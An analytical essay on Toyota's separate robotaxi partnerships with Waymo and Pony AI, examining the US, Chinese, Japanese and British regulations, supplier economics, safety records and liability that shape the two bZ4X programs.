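Pony AI's driving software would make it illegal to import a 2027-model bZ4X from Guangzhou to run as a taxi in Phoenix.

Pony AI could not solve this by setting up an American subsidiary and buying American software. The rule bars Chinese-controlled manufacturers from selling connected cars in the United States, regardless of who wrote the software, and from running commercial services with self-driving cars. The sales ban applies even to cars they build in America, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the rule (2025).

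Toyota would probably need US government permission to import bZ4X taxis from its Guangzhou line, even if it replaced Pony AI's software with Waymo's. Ford needs permission to keep selling the Lincoln Nautilus, which it builds in China for American buyers, because workers install the car's American software in China, according to AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026). A Waymo taxi from Takaoka would not need permission unless it contained Chinese software or connectivity parts.

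The Commerce Department can grant exceptions case by case. Volvo Cars, which the Chinese carmaker Geely controls, said in May 2026 that it had received one. The department doesn't publish its decisions, so outsiders don't know how many companies have applied or what persuaded it to grant an exception. Pony AI would have a harder case to make than Volvo, because its driving software is what the rule is meant to keep out.

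### Changes in 2026

The Trump administration has kept the rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days. In June 2026, the government's online code of regulations still listed the rule's original starting dates (eCFR's *§ 791.308 Exemptions*).

Congress may go further. On 3 December, two House members and two senators, from both parties, announced that they had agreed on the Connected Vehicle Security Act, which would ban the import, manufacture and sale of connected vehicles, software and hardware linked to China (Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles*, 2026). The draft also covers resale and would take effect in phases from January 2027, according to Vimal's *US lawmakers agree to ban vehicles tied to China and foreign adversaries* (2026).

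Neither chamber had passed the bill by 4 December, according to IANS's *US lawmakers reach deal to ban Chinese-linked vehicles* (2026). The bill would change little for Pony AI at first, because the existing rule already keeps its robotaxis off American roads. The main difference is that a later administration could withdraw the rule by itself but would need Congress to repeal a law. A carmaker planning for the 2030s would therefore have even less reason to expect Chinese driving systems in the United States.

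### What Toyota can still share

The 2025 rule does not stop Toyota from building taxis with Pony AI in China while selling other cars in the United States, because the ban applies to the software and the parts, and Toyota is a Japanese company.

The ban on driving software does, however, give Toyota a reason to keep some of the engineering separate. It covers code that "directly enables" automated driving at the level of the whole vehicle. Toyota's control interface, which passes commands from a driving system to the brakes and steering, might qualify. If engineers at Pony AI or GAC Toyota had written part of it, Toyota would have to check that code before sending a Waymo bZ4X to America. The rule excludes firmware, the low-level software that controls a single device, so Toyota should be able to share much of the code inside a brake unit safely.

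Toyota has not named the United States as a market for the Waymo bZ4X, so this problem may never arise. Separating the code now would still take less work than rewriting it later.

### Chinese limits on maps and data

Foreign developers of driving systems in China face several sets of rules rather than a single ban on American systems. The mapping rules are probably the hardest for Waymo.

Foreign organisations may survey land in China only with official approval and a Chinese partner. In 2022, the Ministry of Natural Resources clarified that a car is surveying when its sensors record the coordinates, images or laser measurements of the roads around it, as a robotaxi's sensors do constantly. A company with foreign investors must hire a licensed Chinese firm to collect and handle the data, and China's list of restricted industries bars foreign investment in making navigation maps.

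Waymo needs a detailed map before it opens a service. In China, a local firm would have to make much of that map and would control the results. Waymo could perhaps accept this, but mapping is a central part of its method.

Chinese law also restricts sending the data abroad. Under rules in force since October 2021, companies must store "important" car data in China and pass a government security assessment before exporting it. Important data includes video from outside the car that shows faces or number plates, which is nearly all the video a taxi records in a city. Without that assessment, Waymo's engineers in California could not download video of a day's driving in Shanghai to find out why a car had braked too late.

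Elon Musk told investors in January 2025 that China would not let Tesla send training video out of the country, while the American government would not let it train its system in China. Tesla instead used public internet videos of Chinese streets, which were apparently good enough for driver assistance but would be a weak basis for a driverless taxi.

### Chinese permits

Only a legal entity registered in China can test self-driving cars on Chinese roads. A foreign company can qualify through a subsidiary or joint venture. Local governments then issue permits in stages, first for testing, then for carrying passengers, and finally for charging fares without a safety operator.

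China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026) shows that foreign ownership alone does not disqualify a company from getting a permit for automated driving in China. In October 2026, Volkswagen's joint venture in Anhui province received a licence to test Level 3 driving in the city of Hefei. In the same month, the Chinese carmaker Xpeng received permission for "demonstration operations" of robotaxis in Guangzhou with paying passengers. Volkswagen's licence is much more limited, because a Level 3 car still needs a driver who can take over. Since the venture also has a Chinese partner, the licence does not show that an American robotaxi company could get the same permit as Xpeng.

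China tightened its controls during 2026, mostly in ways that also affected Chinese companies. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China suspended new robotaxi permits for several months after about a hundred self-driving cars went out of control in Wuhan, then resumed them in July. *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026) attributes the freeze to an incident involving Baidu, one of Pony AI's largest Chinese competitors, and reports that Momenta was among the first to receive a licence afterwards, in Shenzhen. Pony AI got its Guangzhou permits in April, either shortly before the freeze or despite it.

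Two further sets of requirements are on the way:

- From 1 July 2027, makers of automated cars must show that their systems are as safe as human drivers. The rules cover robotaxis as well as cars with a human backup, according to The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026).
- New cars with driver assistance will have to support continuous safety monitoring, data recording and remote management, as Kong (2026), in *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban*, reported.

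China's safety rules follow a new United Nations regulation on automated driving, which should bring its technical standards closer to those of other countries. The connectivity requirement has the opposite effect, because a carmaker will need a data link that satisfies Chinese officials, while American officials treat Chinese-made links as a threat. Even if Toyota used the same brakes and battery everywhere, it would probably need different modems and software for the two countries.

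Together, the Chinese rules make Waymo impractical for Toyota in China, although they do not forbid Waymo by name. Waymo has not announced any plan to operate there.

### Japan's three permissions

Japan changed its Road Traffic Act in April 2023 to allow Level 4 driving without a human driver. A driverless taxi service now needs three permissions, and different companies can hold them.

| Permission | Issued by | Likely holder for a Waymo bZ4X |
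|---|---|---|
| Approval of the driving system and the conditions it may drive in | National transport ministry | Toyota or Waymo |
| Permit for driverless operation in a given area | Public safety commission of the prefecture | Whoever runs the cars |
| Licence to carry paying passengers | National transport ministry | A taxi company such as Nihon Kotsu |

The transport ministry checks the vehicle first and approves the driving system for stated conditions.

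The public safety commission, which oversees the prefecture's police, issues the permit for operating the service. The applicant must submit a plan, appoint a supervisor to watch the cars from on board or from a control room, and have staff who can go to the scene after a crash. The commission consults the transport ministry and the local mayor, and it must be satisfied that the service will benefit residents and not seriously obstruct other traffic.

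This is why the planned Tokyo service depends on both national and local approval, as 青山 reported. Toyota and Waymo have not announced who will apply for each permission for the bZ4X. The last column of the table is inferred from the work each company already does.

None of the three permissions depends on the nationality of the driving system. The law as written allows Pony AI to apply for Level 4 approval in Japan with a Japanese taxi company as its partner. The transport ministry or a prefecture could still be slower to trust a Chinese applicant, but that would be a political choice that the rules allow.

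### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024. Under the full system, which the government intends to start in the second half of 2027, the transport secretary authorises a type of vehicle to drive itself if it can do so safely and legally. It must meet the standard of a "careful and competent" human driver, which is stricter than that of an average driver. A company must answer for how each authorised vehicle drives. If no one on board could take over, a licensed operator must also oversee the vehicle's journeys.

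In June 2025, the government announced that it would bring forward small pilots of driverless taxis and buses to spring 2026, rather than wait until 2027 for the first services. The pilots use a permit for automated passenger services that the Act created, which can last up to five years. A taxi-like service also needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London, so a company can meet the national government's requirements and still be refused in a particular city.

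The Waymo bZ4X will probably arrive under the full system, because Toyota and Waymo plan to bring it to the United Kingdom only after 2027. Waymo said in 2025 that it would start a service in London, so by then it should have experience running other cars in Britain.

The Act contains no ban on Chinese driving systems, and Pony AI is relying on that. On 8 October 2026, Pony AI and Uber said they would bring Pony AI's seventh-generation robotaxis to London, with road tests due to begin within weeks. Pony AI said it hoped to begin trials under British rules (Browning, 2026, *Uber to bring Pony AI’s robotaxis to London network alongside Wayve*). Wayve is a British self-driving company that already works with Uber in London.

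A week later, Pony AI and Uber were also in Manchester. *Uber and Pony AI take robotaxis to Manchester* (Browning, 2026) reported that the cars were mapping the streets with safety drivers and no passengers, and that the companies had not set a launch date. An American company could not map streets so freely in Shanghai.

### Where one system would be enough

Waymo cannot, in practice, operate in China, and U.S. law bars Pony AI from the United States. Pony AI can still operate, or at least apply to operate, in most other places.

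| Market | Pony AI's system | Waymo's system | Announced bZ4X robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | In service | No ban by name, but severe limits | Pony AI's |
| United States | Banned from model year 2027 without an exception | In service | None |
| Japan | No ban in the Level 4 rules | In testing | Waymo's |
| United Kingdom | In testing | Planned service | Waymo's |
| Croatia | In service | No announced plan | None |

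Toyota has announced bZ4X robotaxis for China, Japan and the United Kingdom. The law does not bar Pony AI's system from any of the three, so the second step of the argument fails in these markets. Chinese rules explain quite well why Toyota uses a Chinese system in China, but not why it uses Waymo in Japan.

The argument is stronger if Toyota is planning for the United States. The October announcement promises the car to "other Waymo-serviced markets", and most of those are American cities. If Toyota expects to build Waymo taxis for America eventually, it needs a system that American law allows, and it makes sense to gain experience with it in Japan first. Toyota has not given this as its reason.

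### Political risk

Toyota may also be cautious about using Pony AI's system in countries where it is still legal, because the rules could easily change during the life of a taxi designed to last ten years. If a country had, for illustration, a 5% chance each year of banning Chinese driving systems, the chance of a ban within ten years would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

In January 2026, the European Commission proposed a cybersecurity law that would let it restrict suppliers it considers high-risk in sectors including connected and automated vehicles. In the United States, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, has called Chinese-made cars "rolling data collection devices". Toyota sells more cars in the United States than anywhere else, so it has a reason not to be seen bringing a Chinese driving system to US allies.

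This version of the argument is plausible but hard to test. No Toyota executive appears to have said that politics kept Pony AI out of the Japanese program, and a company would be unlikely to admit it. Waymo's larger record of driverless operation could explain the choice equally well.

Other companies have been less cautious. Stellantis, the owner of Peugeot and Fiat, joined a pilot with Pony AI and the ride-hailing company Bolt in Luxembourg in June 2026, according to *小马智行Robotaxi将于伦敦启动道路测试，计划在欧洲五城部署超2000辆* (刘, 2026). Stellantis also sells many cars in America. Uber offers Waymo's cars in some American cities and Pony AI's in Zagreb. Neither company seems to have thought that working with Pony AI outside China would do it too much political harm in Washington.

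### Why these partners and this car

Even where the law requires a Chinese system, it doesn't require Pony AI. Toyota owns shares in Momenta and Didi, which are both developing robotaxis, and Baidu runs a large robotaxi service. Any of the three could satisfy the same mapping and data rules. In Japan, Toyota could have put a system from Tier IV or May Mobility in the bZ4X, since it works with both on the e-Palette.

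The dates also count against a purely legal explanation. Toyota began working with Pony AI in 2019, when it was also planning robotaxis with Uber in America, so it had separate Chinese and American partners more than five years before the Commerce Department's ban. The ban cannot have caused that split, though China's older mapping limits may have influenced the choice of a Chinese partner.

The rule could have encouraged Toyota to keep the programs separate. It came into force on 17 March 2025, six weeks before Toyota and Waymo announced their preliminary agreement. The companies must have been negotiating before the rule took effect, but they could have anticipated it because the department had published a draft the previous September.

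These laws have even less to do with why Toyota uses the same car for both programs. Toyota could have built a minivan for Waymo and kept the bZ4X for Pony AI without breaking any rule in either country. If anything, the American rule makes sharing a car slightly more awkward, because Toyota must track who wrote the software. Cost is a better explanation, since Toyota was already making one electric car in both Japan and China.

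Trade policy helps explain why there are two factories. The United States has charged a 100% tariff on Chinese-made electric cars since 2024, so Guangzhou would be a poor place to build taxis for America. But tariffs don't require separate driving systems, since a carmaker could install the same one at both plants.

### Whether the two bZ4Xs could meet

Pony AI is expanding abroad so quickly that it will probably operate in the same market as Waymo somewhere, though not necessarily with Toyotas. Its commercial service in Zagreb began in April 2026 with Verne and Uber. According to 刘, Pony AI and Verne did not start carrying passengers in fully driverless tests until 10 September, on a route between a business district and the airport.

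Pony AI and Uber plan to put more than 2,000 robotaxis in five European cities, including Zagreb, and also have plans for the Middle East, according to Global Times' *Chinese driverless technology firm to deploy over 2,000 Robotaxis in Europe* (2026). Pony AI has also taken its robotaxis to the United Arab Emirates, Singapore and South Korea, according to Gasgoo's *Pony.ai Officially Announces Expansion into London* (2026). The same article reported that China's new five-year plan for smart vehicles encourages companies to expand abroad. Beijing is therefore unlikely to block Pony AI's expansion, at least for now.

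In April 2026, Pony AI said it would develop an overseas version of its seventh-generation robotaxi, adapted to local rules and roads, and that it expected to deploy more than 1,000 of these vehicles outside China. It did not say which of that generation's three models it would use, and reports on London do not name one either.

The bZ4X would have some advantages abroad. Toyota already sells and repairs the ordinary version in Europe, so Pony AI's local partners could find parts and mechanics for it more easily than for a BAIC. Customers and officials might also be more comfortable with a Toyota than with an unfamiliar Chinese brand.

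The position of the steering wheel is an overlooked obstacle. The Guangzhou taxis have the wheel on the left because China drives on the right. They could operate in Croatia or the Emirates without moving the wheel, but Waymo has not announced a service in either country. Britain, which drives on the left, is the only country where Toyota has promised a Waymo bZ4X and Pony AI is also preparing a service. Pony AI would need a right-hand-drive bZ4X there, which GAC Toyota has not announced. GAC already sells a right-hand-drive Aion V in Thailand, so Pony AI may find it easier to use that car in London.

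The two versions could also end up in the same market if Waymo expanded to continental Europe or the Gulf. Toyota would then supply competing robotaxi companies in the same city, as Hyundai does in America. That would be strong evidence that Toyota, not the law, had divided the programs. A refusal to supply Pony AI outside China would be harder to interpret, because it could come from political caution or a promise to Waymo.

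### Territorial limits in the contracts

There is no public evidence of a territorial limit in either contract. In the October announcement, neither Toyota nor Waymo promised to stay out of any market. The wording leaves out China only because Waymo doesn't operate there.

The plan to deploy 1,000 bZ4Xs in China's tier-one cities is the closest thing to a limit on the Chinese side. *Pony.ai Drives Commercialization at Scale with Lower-Cost Robotaxis* presents this plan separately from the overseas version. That could mean the partners intend the Toyota for China alone, or only that they had not yet chosen a car for other countries. A one-year production target does not restrict where the joint venture may sell its cars later.

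## The case that Toyota is becoming a replaceable supplier

Toyota's freedom to sell robotaxis in any country is worth little if Waymo and Pony AI can easily buy cars from other carmakers. On this view, the two companies will keep the valuable parts of the business, and Toyota will compete with its rivals to supply the cheapest suitable car.

No prominent critic appears to have made this argument about the two bZ4X programs, but carmakers have long worried about becoming replaceable suppliers. In January 2018 Akio Toyoda, then Toyota's president, said at the CES trade show that his company's competitors now included Google, Apple and Facebook. Chen Hong, chairman of the Chinese carmaker SAIC, gave the best-known version of the worry in 2021. He told shareholders that if SAIC bought a complete driving system from the technology company Huawei, Huawei would become the soul and SAIC the body.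 SAIC still launched a car brand with Huawei in 2025.

### What the driving company keeps

Passengers in the bZ4X programs book through Waymo, Pony AI or one of their partners. Toyota has not announced a booking app in either country, so it has no direct way to win passengers' loyalty or set their fares.

The driving company also controls what its software learns. If a Toyota taxi comes to a confusing junction, Waymo can use the recording to improve software that also runs in a Hyundai, while what Toyota learns about its own brakes helps only Toyota's cars.

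Waymo could replace Toyota more easily than Toyota could replace Waymo. When Waymo adopts a new car model, it has to rearrange the sensors and repeat many safety tests, but it keeps its maps, most of its software and its customers. If Toyota lost Waymo, it would need another company with a driverless system, permission to use it and a way to reach passengers. Few companies outside China have all three.

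Leo Wang, Pony AI's chief financial officer, unintentionally gave the critics some support in August 2026. When an analyst asked how the company's co-built fleets work, Wang said in Pony AI's *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026) that most involve three parties: Pony AI supplies "our Gen 7 Robotaxi" with its driving system, a booking platform brings the passengers, and an operating company looks after the cars. He did not mention a carmaker. His examples were all overseas deals, and the carmakers may not be parties to those contracts. Even so, the carmaker's position in the business he described is roughly that of a parts supplier.

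### Waymo's other cars

Waymo has replaced carmakers before. In 2018 it announced plans for up to 62,000 Chrysler Pacifica minivans and up to 20,000 Jaguar I-PACEs. It retired the Pacificas in 2023 after using only a small fraction of the 62,000. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the whole fleet was about 4,000 cars in October 2026. Even if all of them were Jaguars, that would be a fifth of the maximum announced for that model.

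Waymo is now moving from the Jaguar to the Zeekr-built Ojai. ChinaTechNews reported in *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026) that about 300 Ojais were in Waymo's commercial fleet in August. In *Waymo Depot in San Francisco On 10/07/2026*, the blogger Herger (2026) counted about 102 Ojais and 98 Jaguars at one depot on 7 October, the first time he had seen more Ojais than Jaguars there. A count from one depot on one afternoon is weak evidence about the whole fleet, but the shift toward the Ojai is clear.

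Waymo's planned growth is much larger than anything Toyota has announced. DiMauro reported that Waymo wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 and will use some of the $5 billion it recently borrowed to get them. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) also gives a target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. Waymo would then need another 12,000 cars in 2027, or 1,000 a month. Toyota and Waymo won't begin testing the bZ4X until that year, and 100 of them would make up only 0.5% of a 20,000-car fleet.

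Most of the new cars will therefore have to come from Zeekr and Hyundai. Hyundai said in 2024 that it would supply Waymo with a significant number of Ioniq 5s over several years, but neither company published a figure.

However, Waymo's alternatives are weaker than they first appear. Jaguar has stopped making the I-PACE. The Ojai has a Chinese-built body, so the bill now before the US Congress could cut off its supply. The Ioniq 5 is the only alternative both in production and free of Chinese ties. Hyundai sells a right-hand-drive version in Japan and Britain, so Hyundai could in principle replace Toyota in both countries.

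Waymo's expansion plans also give it a reason to keep Toyota. Besides Japan and England, Waymo is preparing to enter Canada, Singapore, South Korea and several countries in continental Europe, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026). Waymo needs 1,000 cars a month and would find it hard to turn away a supplier like Toyota, which has factories on several continents.

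### Pony AI's other cars

Pony AI began producing its current generation of taxis without Toyota. More than 600 had left the assembly lines by November 2025, according to MarketBeat's *Pony AI Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). All must have been GAC or BAIC models, because the first production bZ4X came three months later.

Pony AI's overseas orders could also go to those two carmakers. On the August call, its chief executive, James Peng, said the company had "secured over 4,000 vehicle commitments" abroad. But *Unaudited Financial Results for the Second Quarter* (2026), published the same day, describes the total as vehicles "under agreements in negotiation", with a contract for only the 2,000 or more that Uber will deploy in Europe. That contract alone is about twice the size of the bZ4X plan, and Pony AI has not said that any of those cars will be Toyotas.

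| Driving company | Car | Carmaker | Latest public figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | I-PACE | Jaguar | Probably most of about 4,000 cars |
| Waymo | Ojai | Zeekr | About 300 in August 2026 |
| Waymo | Ioniq 5 | Hyundai | No published number |
| Waymo | bZ4X | Toyota | Tests to begin in 2027 |
| Pony AI | Aion V and Arcfox Alpha T5 | GAC and BAIC | More than 600 together in November 2025 |
| Pony AI | bZ4X | Toyota | 1,000 planned for 2026 |

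In China, though, Toyota could also replace Pony AI. Baidu's robotaxi service covered 30 cities by October 2026, and WeRide, another Chinese developer, had a fleet of more than 1,800 vehicles at the end of July, according to 虎嗅网's *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026). The same analysis warned that Pony AI cannot monopolise city permits, outside capital or carmakers' production capacity. GAC Toyota could offer its robotaxi line to one of Pony AI's competitors, although the joint venture's contracts might prevent it.

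The case that Toyota is becoming a replaceable supplier is stronger for Waymo than for Pony AI, because Waymo has few equals outside China, while Pony AI has several rivals in China that can satisfy the same laws.

### Toyota's own driving software

A carmaker with a good driving system of its own could refuse a bad deal. Toyota has spent years trying to develop one.

In 2018 Toyota founded a software company in Tokyo with its parts suppliers Denso and Aisin, and the three planned to invest more than 300 billion yen in it. The company became Woven Planet in January 2021. That April, Woven Planet agreed to buy Lyft's self-driving unit, Level 5, for $550 million, with $200 million due upfront and the rest over five years. About 300 Lyft employees were to join Woven Planet.

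Lyft had started Level 5 to develop driverless taxis, but Woven Planet soon focused more on privately owned cars. In 2022 it said it was training its software on data from cameras cheap enough for Toyota to fit to many vehicles, not just a few costly test cars. Woven Planet became Woven by Toyota in 2023. Its most visible product is Arene, a software platform that first reached customers in the RAV4 that Toyota unveiled in 2025. Toyota uses Arene to develop driver assistance and the software behind the car's screens, neither of which requires a Level 4 driving system.

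Toyota evidently thought driverless technology was worth owning, since it bought a team from Lyft that was developing it. But Woven by Toyota has not announced a driverless taxi system that could replace Waymo's or Pony AI's, and Toyota now depends on other companies for robotaxis. This is the best evidence for the view that Toyota is becoming a replaceable supplier.

Lack of money doesn't explain the outcome. Pony AI spent $60.1 million on research and development (R&D) in the third quarter of 2026, according to *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩*. At that rate, the price of Level 5 would cover a little over two years of Pony AI's R&D. Pony AI's annual rate is less than 3% of the approximately 1.3 trillion yen Toyota spends on R&D each year. Toyota could pay for another attempt, but it would start many years and millions of driverless miles behind.

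Toyota's investment in Woven still has some value in negotiations. Woven's engineers can judge whether a partner's software is good and reasonably priced. They also write vehicle software that a self-driving company may have to work with.

### The talks about private cars

Toyota's talks with Waymo about personally owned vehicles could matter far more than the taxis, because Toyota sells more than ten million cars a year. If one million of them carried a Waymo system and Toyota paid a licence fee of $1,000 for each, Waymo would receive $1 billion a year. Both numbers are invented, but even a tenth of that would be more than GAC Toyota is likely to receive for 1,000 taxis.

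As of October 2026, the talks were still exploratory, and the companies had not named a car, a level of automation or a date. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors in April 2025 that personal ownership was a future option for Waymo, so both sides have an interest.

The Japanese announcement connects the talks more closely to Woven by Toyota than the English one does. In English, Toyota described the three companies' road safety study as one of several "additional initiatives". In Japanese, right after a sentence about private cars, Toyota called it work that leads towards "such future collaboration". The study may therefore be a first step towards using Waymo's technology in cars that Toyota sells to the public, or it could be a modest research project that Toyota described optimistically.

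An agreement with Waymo could help or hurt Toyota, depending on whether it was exclusive. If Waymo worked only with Toyota for several years, Toyota could sell a feature that no other carmaker had. If Waymo sold the same system to Hyundai and Volkswagen, buyers would have less reason to prefer a Toyota, and Waymo would be an essential supplier to Toyota's main business. Toyota already buys driver-assistance technology from Momenta and Nvidia, which gives it some protection against depending on Waymo.

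Woven by Toyota's role has become less prominent. The 2025 agreement called it a "strategic enabler" of the partnership. In the 2026 text, Toyota mentions it only when discussing the road-safety study. That may mean Toyota now expects Waymo to provide the driving software for some private cars while Woven provides the underlying platform, but neither company has said so.

### What 1,000 taxis would earn

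Toyota and Pony AI have not published the price of a bZ4X robotaxi, so the following comparison assumes that GAC Toyota receives 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) for each base vehicle without the driving system.

At that price, 1,000 cars would bring in 200 million yuan, or roughly $30 million. That would equal about 0.01% of Toyota's sales in the year to March 2025, which were about 48 trillion yen, or $320 billion at 150 yen to the dollar. Toyota records its share of GAC Toyota's profit, along with any income from parts and licences, but doesn't count the venture's car sales as its own.

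For the fares, Pony AI has published several daily net revenue figures for its seventh-generation taxis, but they come from models other than the bZ4X. The table assumes that every car works every day of the year.

| Daily net revenue per car | Where and when | Yearly total for 1,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| 299 yuan | Guangzhou, reported in November 2025 | 109 million yuan |
| 338 yuan | Shenzhen, average for February 2026 | 123 million yuan |
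| 394 yuan | Shenzhen, record day on 22 March 2026 | 144 million yuan |

The middle figure, from *Pony.ai Achieves Gen-7 Robotaxi Unit Economics Breakeven in Shenzhen* (2026), is the most useful because it covers a whole month, though that month included the Chinese New Year holiday, when demand was higher than usual. The highest figure, which Longport (2026) reported, reflects a good day. For scale, Pony AI's robotaxi revenue for all of 2025 was 116 million yuan, according to Caixin Global's *Pony AI achieves per vehicle profit milestone in two cities* (2026).

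At 338 yuan a day, a taxi's fares would exceed the price of its base vehicle after about 20 months. Tiancheng Lou, Pony AI's chief technology officer, said in August that a typical ride-hailing car covers about 300 kilometres a day. At that pace, a taxi would reach its design limit of 600,000 kilometres in 2,000 days, or five and a half years, and would have collected 676,000 yuan. The base vehicle's price would equal 30% of that. If the taxi drove less each day but lasted ten years at the same daily revenue, the share would fall to 16%.

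So the critics are right that most of the revenue goes to someone other than the carmaker, but it's less clear that most of the profit does. Pony AI cited the 338 yuan figure when it announced that its Shenzhen taxis had broken even, meaning that fares roughly covered the cost of running them. Those costs include the loss in value of the car and its driving system, charging, maintenance, insurance, remote assistance, labour, parking and network equipment. They don't include research or head-office staff, and Pony AI as a whole still loses money.

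Toyota, by contrast, can profit on a car the day it sells it, if the price covers the engineering. It would lose very little if fares fell, unless its joint venture owned the taxis. A replaceable supplier can do reasonably well while its customers are losing money. The critics' prediction applies to a later stage, when research costs per taxi are low and a few driving companies dominate the market.

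### Waymo's safety record

Toyota's name is on all of these cars, so mistakes by Waymo or Pony AI could damage a brand that Toyota has spent decades building. The size of that risk depends first on how safely their systems drive.

Waymo has published far more evidence than Pony AI. It divides the number of crashes its cars have with no human at the wheel, including those other drivers cause, by the distance driven. It compares this rate with an estimate for human drivers in the same cities, which its researchers build from police crash records and traffic data. They give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most and correct for injury crashes never reported to the police.

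Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than it would expect from comparable human drivers, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026).

Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, gave a larger number in the October announcement with Toyota, saying Waymo was "up to 20x safer" than human drivers in the areas where it operates. This referred only to crashes with serious injuries, and "up to" suggests that he chose the most favourable result. The ratio is also unstable because serious crashes are rare. If human drivers would have had 60 serious crashes over some distance and Waymo had three, Waymo would be 20 times safer, but three more crashes would reduce that to 10 times.

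Waymo does this analysis itself, but outsiders can check much of it against the crash reports that Waymo has to file and US regulators publish. For Toyota, the record's main limitation is that it comes from other carmakers' vehicles in American cities, where traffic drives on the right. It is good evidence about the software but weaker evidence about how a bZ4X will behave in Tokyo.

Crash statistics also miss some failures. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction. One tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the United States for the second time that year but kept operating on city streets, Fortune reported.

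By the end of the month Waymo had also issued two safety recalls on the same day, one of them without a remedy yet, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, November 2026). A recall of driving software usually requires an update rather than a visit to a garage. Waymo files such recalls in its own name. When it did so in December 2025, after its cars had passed stopped school buses, Jaguar did not have to recall the cars.

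### What is known about Pony AI's record

Pony AI has not published a comparable analysis of its crashes. Its most informative recent figure is the insurance premium for a seventh-generation taxi, which fell by 19% on renewal, according to its third-quarter results. Insurers have a good reason to count claims carefully, so this is some evidence of safe driving. But an operator with a larger fleet can also negotiate a lower premium, and the premium doesn't measure how many people the taxis have injured.

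In October 2021 a driverless Pony AI car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in Fremont, California. Nobody was hurt, but the state suspended the company's permit for driverless tests. In 2022 Pony AI recalled the software in three cars, which American regulators described as the first recall of an automated driving system. That year California also withdrew the company's permit for tests with safety drivers because Pony AI had failed to monitor their driving records properly. In May 2025 one of its taxis caught fire in Beijing, but nobody was hurt.

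These incidents are too few, and mostly too old, to show whether the present system is safe. Toyota presumably knows much more than the public, since it helped validate the car. A buyer of an ordinary bZ4X lacks that information and may judge Toyota by the next video of a robotaxi making a driving error.

### The risk to Toyota's name

In August 2021 an automated Toyota e-Palette shuttle hit a visually impaired athlete in the Paralympic village in Tokyo, even though staff were on board. Toyota suspended the service, and Akio Toyoda apologised publicly. Toyota had also paused its own automated tests on American public roads in 2018, after one of Uber's test cars, a Volvo, killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

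Even a small loss of trust could cost Toyota more than the taxis bring in. If a serious crash put off one Toyota buyer in a thousand, the company would lose about 10,000 car sales a year, ten times the number of robotaxis planned for China in 2026.

Passengers might not blame Toyota for a software failure, though. When protesters burned several of Waymo's Jaguars in Los Angeles in June 2025, most headlines called them Waymos. If people treat the bZ4X the same way, a failure should do Toyota less harm. But Toyota would also get less credit for a good ride, and passengers would hardly notice if Waymo switched to a Hyundai.

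### Who is liable

The contracts that divide liability between Toyota and its two partners are private, but the law determines some of what an injured person can do.

- **Japan:** The victim can claim compensation from whoever operates the car for their own benefit, which usually means the owner or the taxi company. That company or its insurer can then try to recover the money from Toyota or Waymo if a defect caused the crash.
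- **Britain:** The insurer pays the victim first when an insured car was driving itself, and can then claim against whoever was at fault. Toyota and Waymo have not announced which of them would answer to the government for how the car drives, as the 2024 Act requires.
- **China:** Local rules matter most. In Shenzhen, the owner or manager of a driverless car pays for a crash that is the car's fault, and can then claim against the maker if there was a defect.

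Under the Chinese arrangement, it matters who owns the bZ4X taxis. If the joint venture owns them and expands to Shenzhen, it might have to pay up front, and the Toyota companies would bear part of any loss as shareholders.

Suppose a Waymo bZ4X in Tokyo brakes too late and injures a cyclist. The taxi company's insurer compensates her and then examines the car's records. If Waymo's software sent the brake command too late, the insurer would probably claim against Waymo. If the command came in time but the brakes responded slowly, the insurer would more likely claim against Toyota.

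The records might instead show that a sensor was pointing two degrees to the left because someone at Takaoka had fitted it badly. Toyota could then be responsible for a failure in Waymo's equipment, a risk it would avoid if it only shipped cars without sensors. Factory integration gives Toyota a more important job but probably more liability, and only the contract would show whether Waymo pays enough to compensate.

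### How hard Toyota would be to replace

A driving company can't replace a carmaker quickly unless it already works with another. Waymo announced its work with Zeekr in December 2021 and the first public rides in May 2026, more than four years later. Pony AI and Toyota needed more than three years to get from their joint-venture agreement to the public service in Guangzhou. Factory integration should make a change even slower, because a new carmaker would have to learn how to install and test the driving system.

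But Waymo and Pony AI both already work with other carmakers. They can reduce their dependence on Toyota simply by ordering more cars from Hyundai or GAC and fewer bZ4Xs from Takaoka or Guangzhou. Factory integration therefore protects Toyota less against these existing suppliers than against a newcomer.

Self-driving companies also have a practical reason not to rely on a single car model. In June 2022, soon after the bZ4X went on sale, Toyota recalled about 2,700 of them because the wheel bolts could loosen. It told owners not to drive them until it had a fix, which took until October. A recall like that would stop an all-Toyota taxi fleet for months. Waymo and Pony AI would be wise to buy from several carmakers even if they thought Toyota was the best.

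Toyota's joint venture with Pony AI is a better defence, at least in China. Gasgoo's *Pony.ai's 7th-Generation Robotaxi Achieves Profitability in Shenzhen* (2026) names Toyota among the partners with which Pony AI builds fleets. Toyota therefore stands to receive part of the fares, and if it kept its stake in Pony AI, it would also benefit from a rise in the share price. But the partners in these fleets pay for the cars and pay Pony AI for the software.

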